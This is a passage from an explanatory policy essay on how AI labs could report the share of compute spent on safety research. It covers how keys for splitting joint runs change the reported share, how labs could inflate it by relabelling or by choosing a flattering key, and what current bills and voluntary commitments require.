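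To see how the key affects such rules, suppose again that the example lab uses another 1,000 units to serve customers, for a total of 2,000. A 15% cap would allow it 300 units of capability compute, and a 25% floor would require 500 units of safety compute. For simplicity, the table leaves out the floor's requirement to publish the research.

| Rule | Joint runs count as capability | Joint runs count as safety |
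|---|---|---|
| Cap of 300 units on capability | 940 units, so it must cut 640 | 380 units, so it must cut 80 |
| Floor of 500 units for safety | 60 units, so it must add 440 | 620 units, so it already complies |

A legislature that wrote either percentage into law without a key would leave the size of the obligation to whoever filled in the form.

The model in Gan's paper on frontier compute illustrates how much the safety share could matter, though its risk figures come from an assumed scenario. In the baseline, a lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If the lab raises the safety share to 14.8% by moving compute from serving customers, the probability falls to 57.7%.

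Suppose a regulator sets a floor of 14.8% and the lab meets it by relabelling. The lab would have to count another 9.8 percentage points of its compute as safety, which is about a fifth of its capability research. A lab with large joint runs could do that just by changing the rule it uses to split them. It would report full compliance without having moved any chips to safety work, and in the model the probability of catastrophe would still be 75%.

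A regulator in this model would need more than accurate labels, because safety work can also speed up capabilities. Gan tests 13 assumptions about how safety research works, including some where safety compute advances capabilities a fifth as much as the same amount of compute spent on capability research. The regulator has to commit to fixed shares before knowing which assumption is true. In one main case, the worst mistake makes the probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed regulator could achieve. Learning in advance whether safety work advances capabilities would eliminate that gap, but learning whether safety research is weak wouldn't reduce it.

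The exercise assumes that this knowledge can be had without effort or error, which won't be the case. It still suggests that a regulator should ask for more than a label on each run, since how strict the floor should be depends on the side effects of the safety runs.

Gan compares six rules by what a regulator would have to observe. Minimum compute shares depend on how the lab classifies its compute, but some of the other rules don't, so they need no key for splitting shared runs. To enforce a lag, under which capability research may use only models several months old, the regulator has to know which model the research uses. To enforce a ceiling on risk, the regulator needs outside assessors' estimate of the risk. Lifland replies that a lag still requires a full account of the company's compute, because the company could otherwise run the restricted model on unmonitored chips. That account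 has to separate internal work from customers' work, but it wouldn't have to divide post-training between safety and capability.

### Would it tell rivals too much?

Labs have a fair reason to dislike detailed disclosure. Readers could infer something about the next model from the size of a pretraining run, and a series of reports would show when the run started and finished.

Publishing proportions deals with the first worry. The example lab could state that 6% of its development compute was direct safety work, 56% was joint and 38% was direct capability work. Readers could still calculate the limits, and rivals would learn nothing about the number of chips. If a company has public accounts, the total is partly known anyway. Gan uses Anthropic's registration statement to put its spending on compute and infrastructure at $5.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026.

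Frequent reports make it harder for a lab to hide the timing of its runs. If the example lab's pretraining runs for 8 of the quarter's 13 weeks, joint compute is about 63% of the total in those weeks and 37% in the others. A rival that saw the figure drop between two fortnightly reports would know that the run had ended. A quarterly report would show only the overall figure of 56%, which doesn't reveal when the run ended. For a safety share, the longer period is better because it reveals less about the schedule and depends less on which week the lab picks. A regulator enforcing a cap may still want the fortnightly numbers in private.

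The lab can also show the full list of runs to an auditor and publish only the totals. Lifland would accept something close to this, since he considers outside verification essential and publication desirable but less necessary. But the public then has to trust the auditor.

AI companies already seem to ask for a lot of trust. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 model developers and found that readers could directly verify only 21% of them from the released material. The audit was a proof of concept with its own scoring scheme, so the exact percentage shouldn't carry much weight. A safety share would need unusually little extra disclosure, though. Three totals would let readers check the lab's arithmetic, even if they had to take the totals themselves on trust.

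### Picking the key that flatters

A lab that has to disclose its key can still choose the one that makes it look best. The example lab could adopt the any-safety-purpose key, explain it clearly and put 62.0% in the headline, which is all most people would read.

The percentage would be easier to interpret if the lab fixed its key for splitting shared runs before the reporting period started, so that it couldn't compare thirteen results and pick one. The lab should also publish the direct-only share and at least one other share as prominently as its own figure, because it would find 62.0% harder to headline with 6.0% beside it. If it later changes the key, it should restate its earlier figures.

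A lab could meet both requirements and still inflate its safety share earlier, when it sorts its runs. If the example lab recorded its 60 units of dual-purpose research as direct safety work, direct safety compute would double to 120 units and joint compute would fall to 500. The upper limit would stay at 62.0%, but the lower limit, meant to be the cautious figure, would rise from 6.0% to 12.0%.

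The random sample of projects that Dean and Larsen propose would help here. Half of this lab's supposed direct safety compute is now work on reward models and oversight methods, so about 15 of the 30 published descriptions would cover such work. Outside researchers could then say publicly whether they thought it belonged in that category.

### Why not one key for everyone?

A regulator could make most of this disclosure unnecessary by choosing one key and requiring every lab to use it. That would remove the problem of labs picking their own, and it would give reporters fewer figures to confuse than a page of alternatives would. Reporters have already confused two of Anthropic's percentages, even though the company had said what each one measured.

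If a regulator required every lab to use the same key, the figures would be comparable, but that wouldn't make them correct. Lab B ranks above the example lab under the direct-only key and below it under equal halves, so the regulator's choice of key would determine which lab ranked higher.

Labs would also adapt their work to the rule for splitting shared runs. If only direct safety runs counted, a lab would have a reason to train refusals in a separate run, even when a combined run would produce a safer model. If any run with a safety purpose counted, a lab could add a few safety documents to every large run so that the run counted.

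A regulator can combine the two approaches by prescribing one rule for splitting shared runs in the headline percentage and also requiring labs to disclose their direct safety compute, joint compute and total compute. Readers can then compare labs quickly by the headline percentage, and anyone who disagrees with the prescribed rule can recalculate the percentage with a different one.

### What labs have to disclose now

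Labs have to disclose very little of this. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* names three state transparency bills that Anthropic has supported: SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. SB 53 and RAISE cover safety frameworks and the reporting of serious incidents, and neither requires a lab to publish how it divides its compute.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, sets no amount of compute for safety research, as Gan points out. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with internal controls, independent auditors and a board committee.

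Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a further proposal on November 30. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it would require independent safety tests, outside evaluators with "employee-like access", and risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. It would also tie further progress to safety thresholds. These are ideas for legislation, and the five rules that InfoCom describes don't include a duty to publish a compute split.

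The labs' voluntary commitments go further than the law on access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a plan Amodei put forward in September, under which evaluators would work inside each company permanently. They would check whether the company followed its stated practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its training processes and finished models. InfoCom reports that Anthropic already works with evaluators who have inside access. OpenAI has announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, as thezvi notes in *AI #197*.

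People with that kind of access could check every line of a basis statement except the stand-alone estimates. Anthropic has said that its evaluators will monitor measurements like its July figures, but a lab that promises access isn't committing to publish its joint compute or its key.

A lab should disclose who paid for the check of its percentage as well as who did it. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens, covered by credits that OpenAI had paid for. This doesn't discredit the result, since companies also pay their financial auditors, but readers should know about it. Stan also reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028.

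Record-keeping may be a bigger obstacle than access. According to its registration statement, which Gan quotes, Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its 6% figure is based on best-effort labels for a single week. To fill in a basis statement for a whole quarter, it would have to start labelling its runs as they happen.
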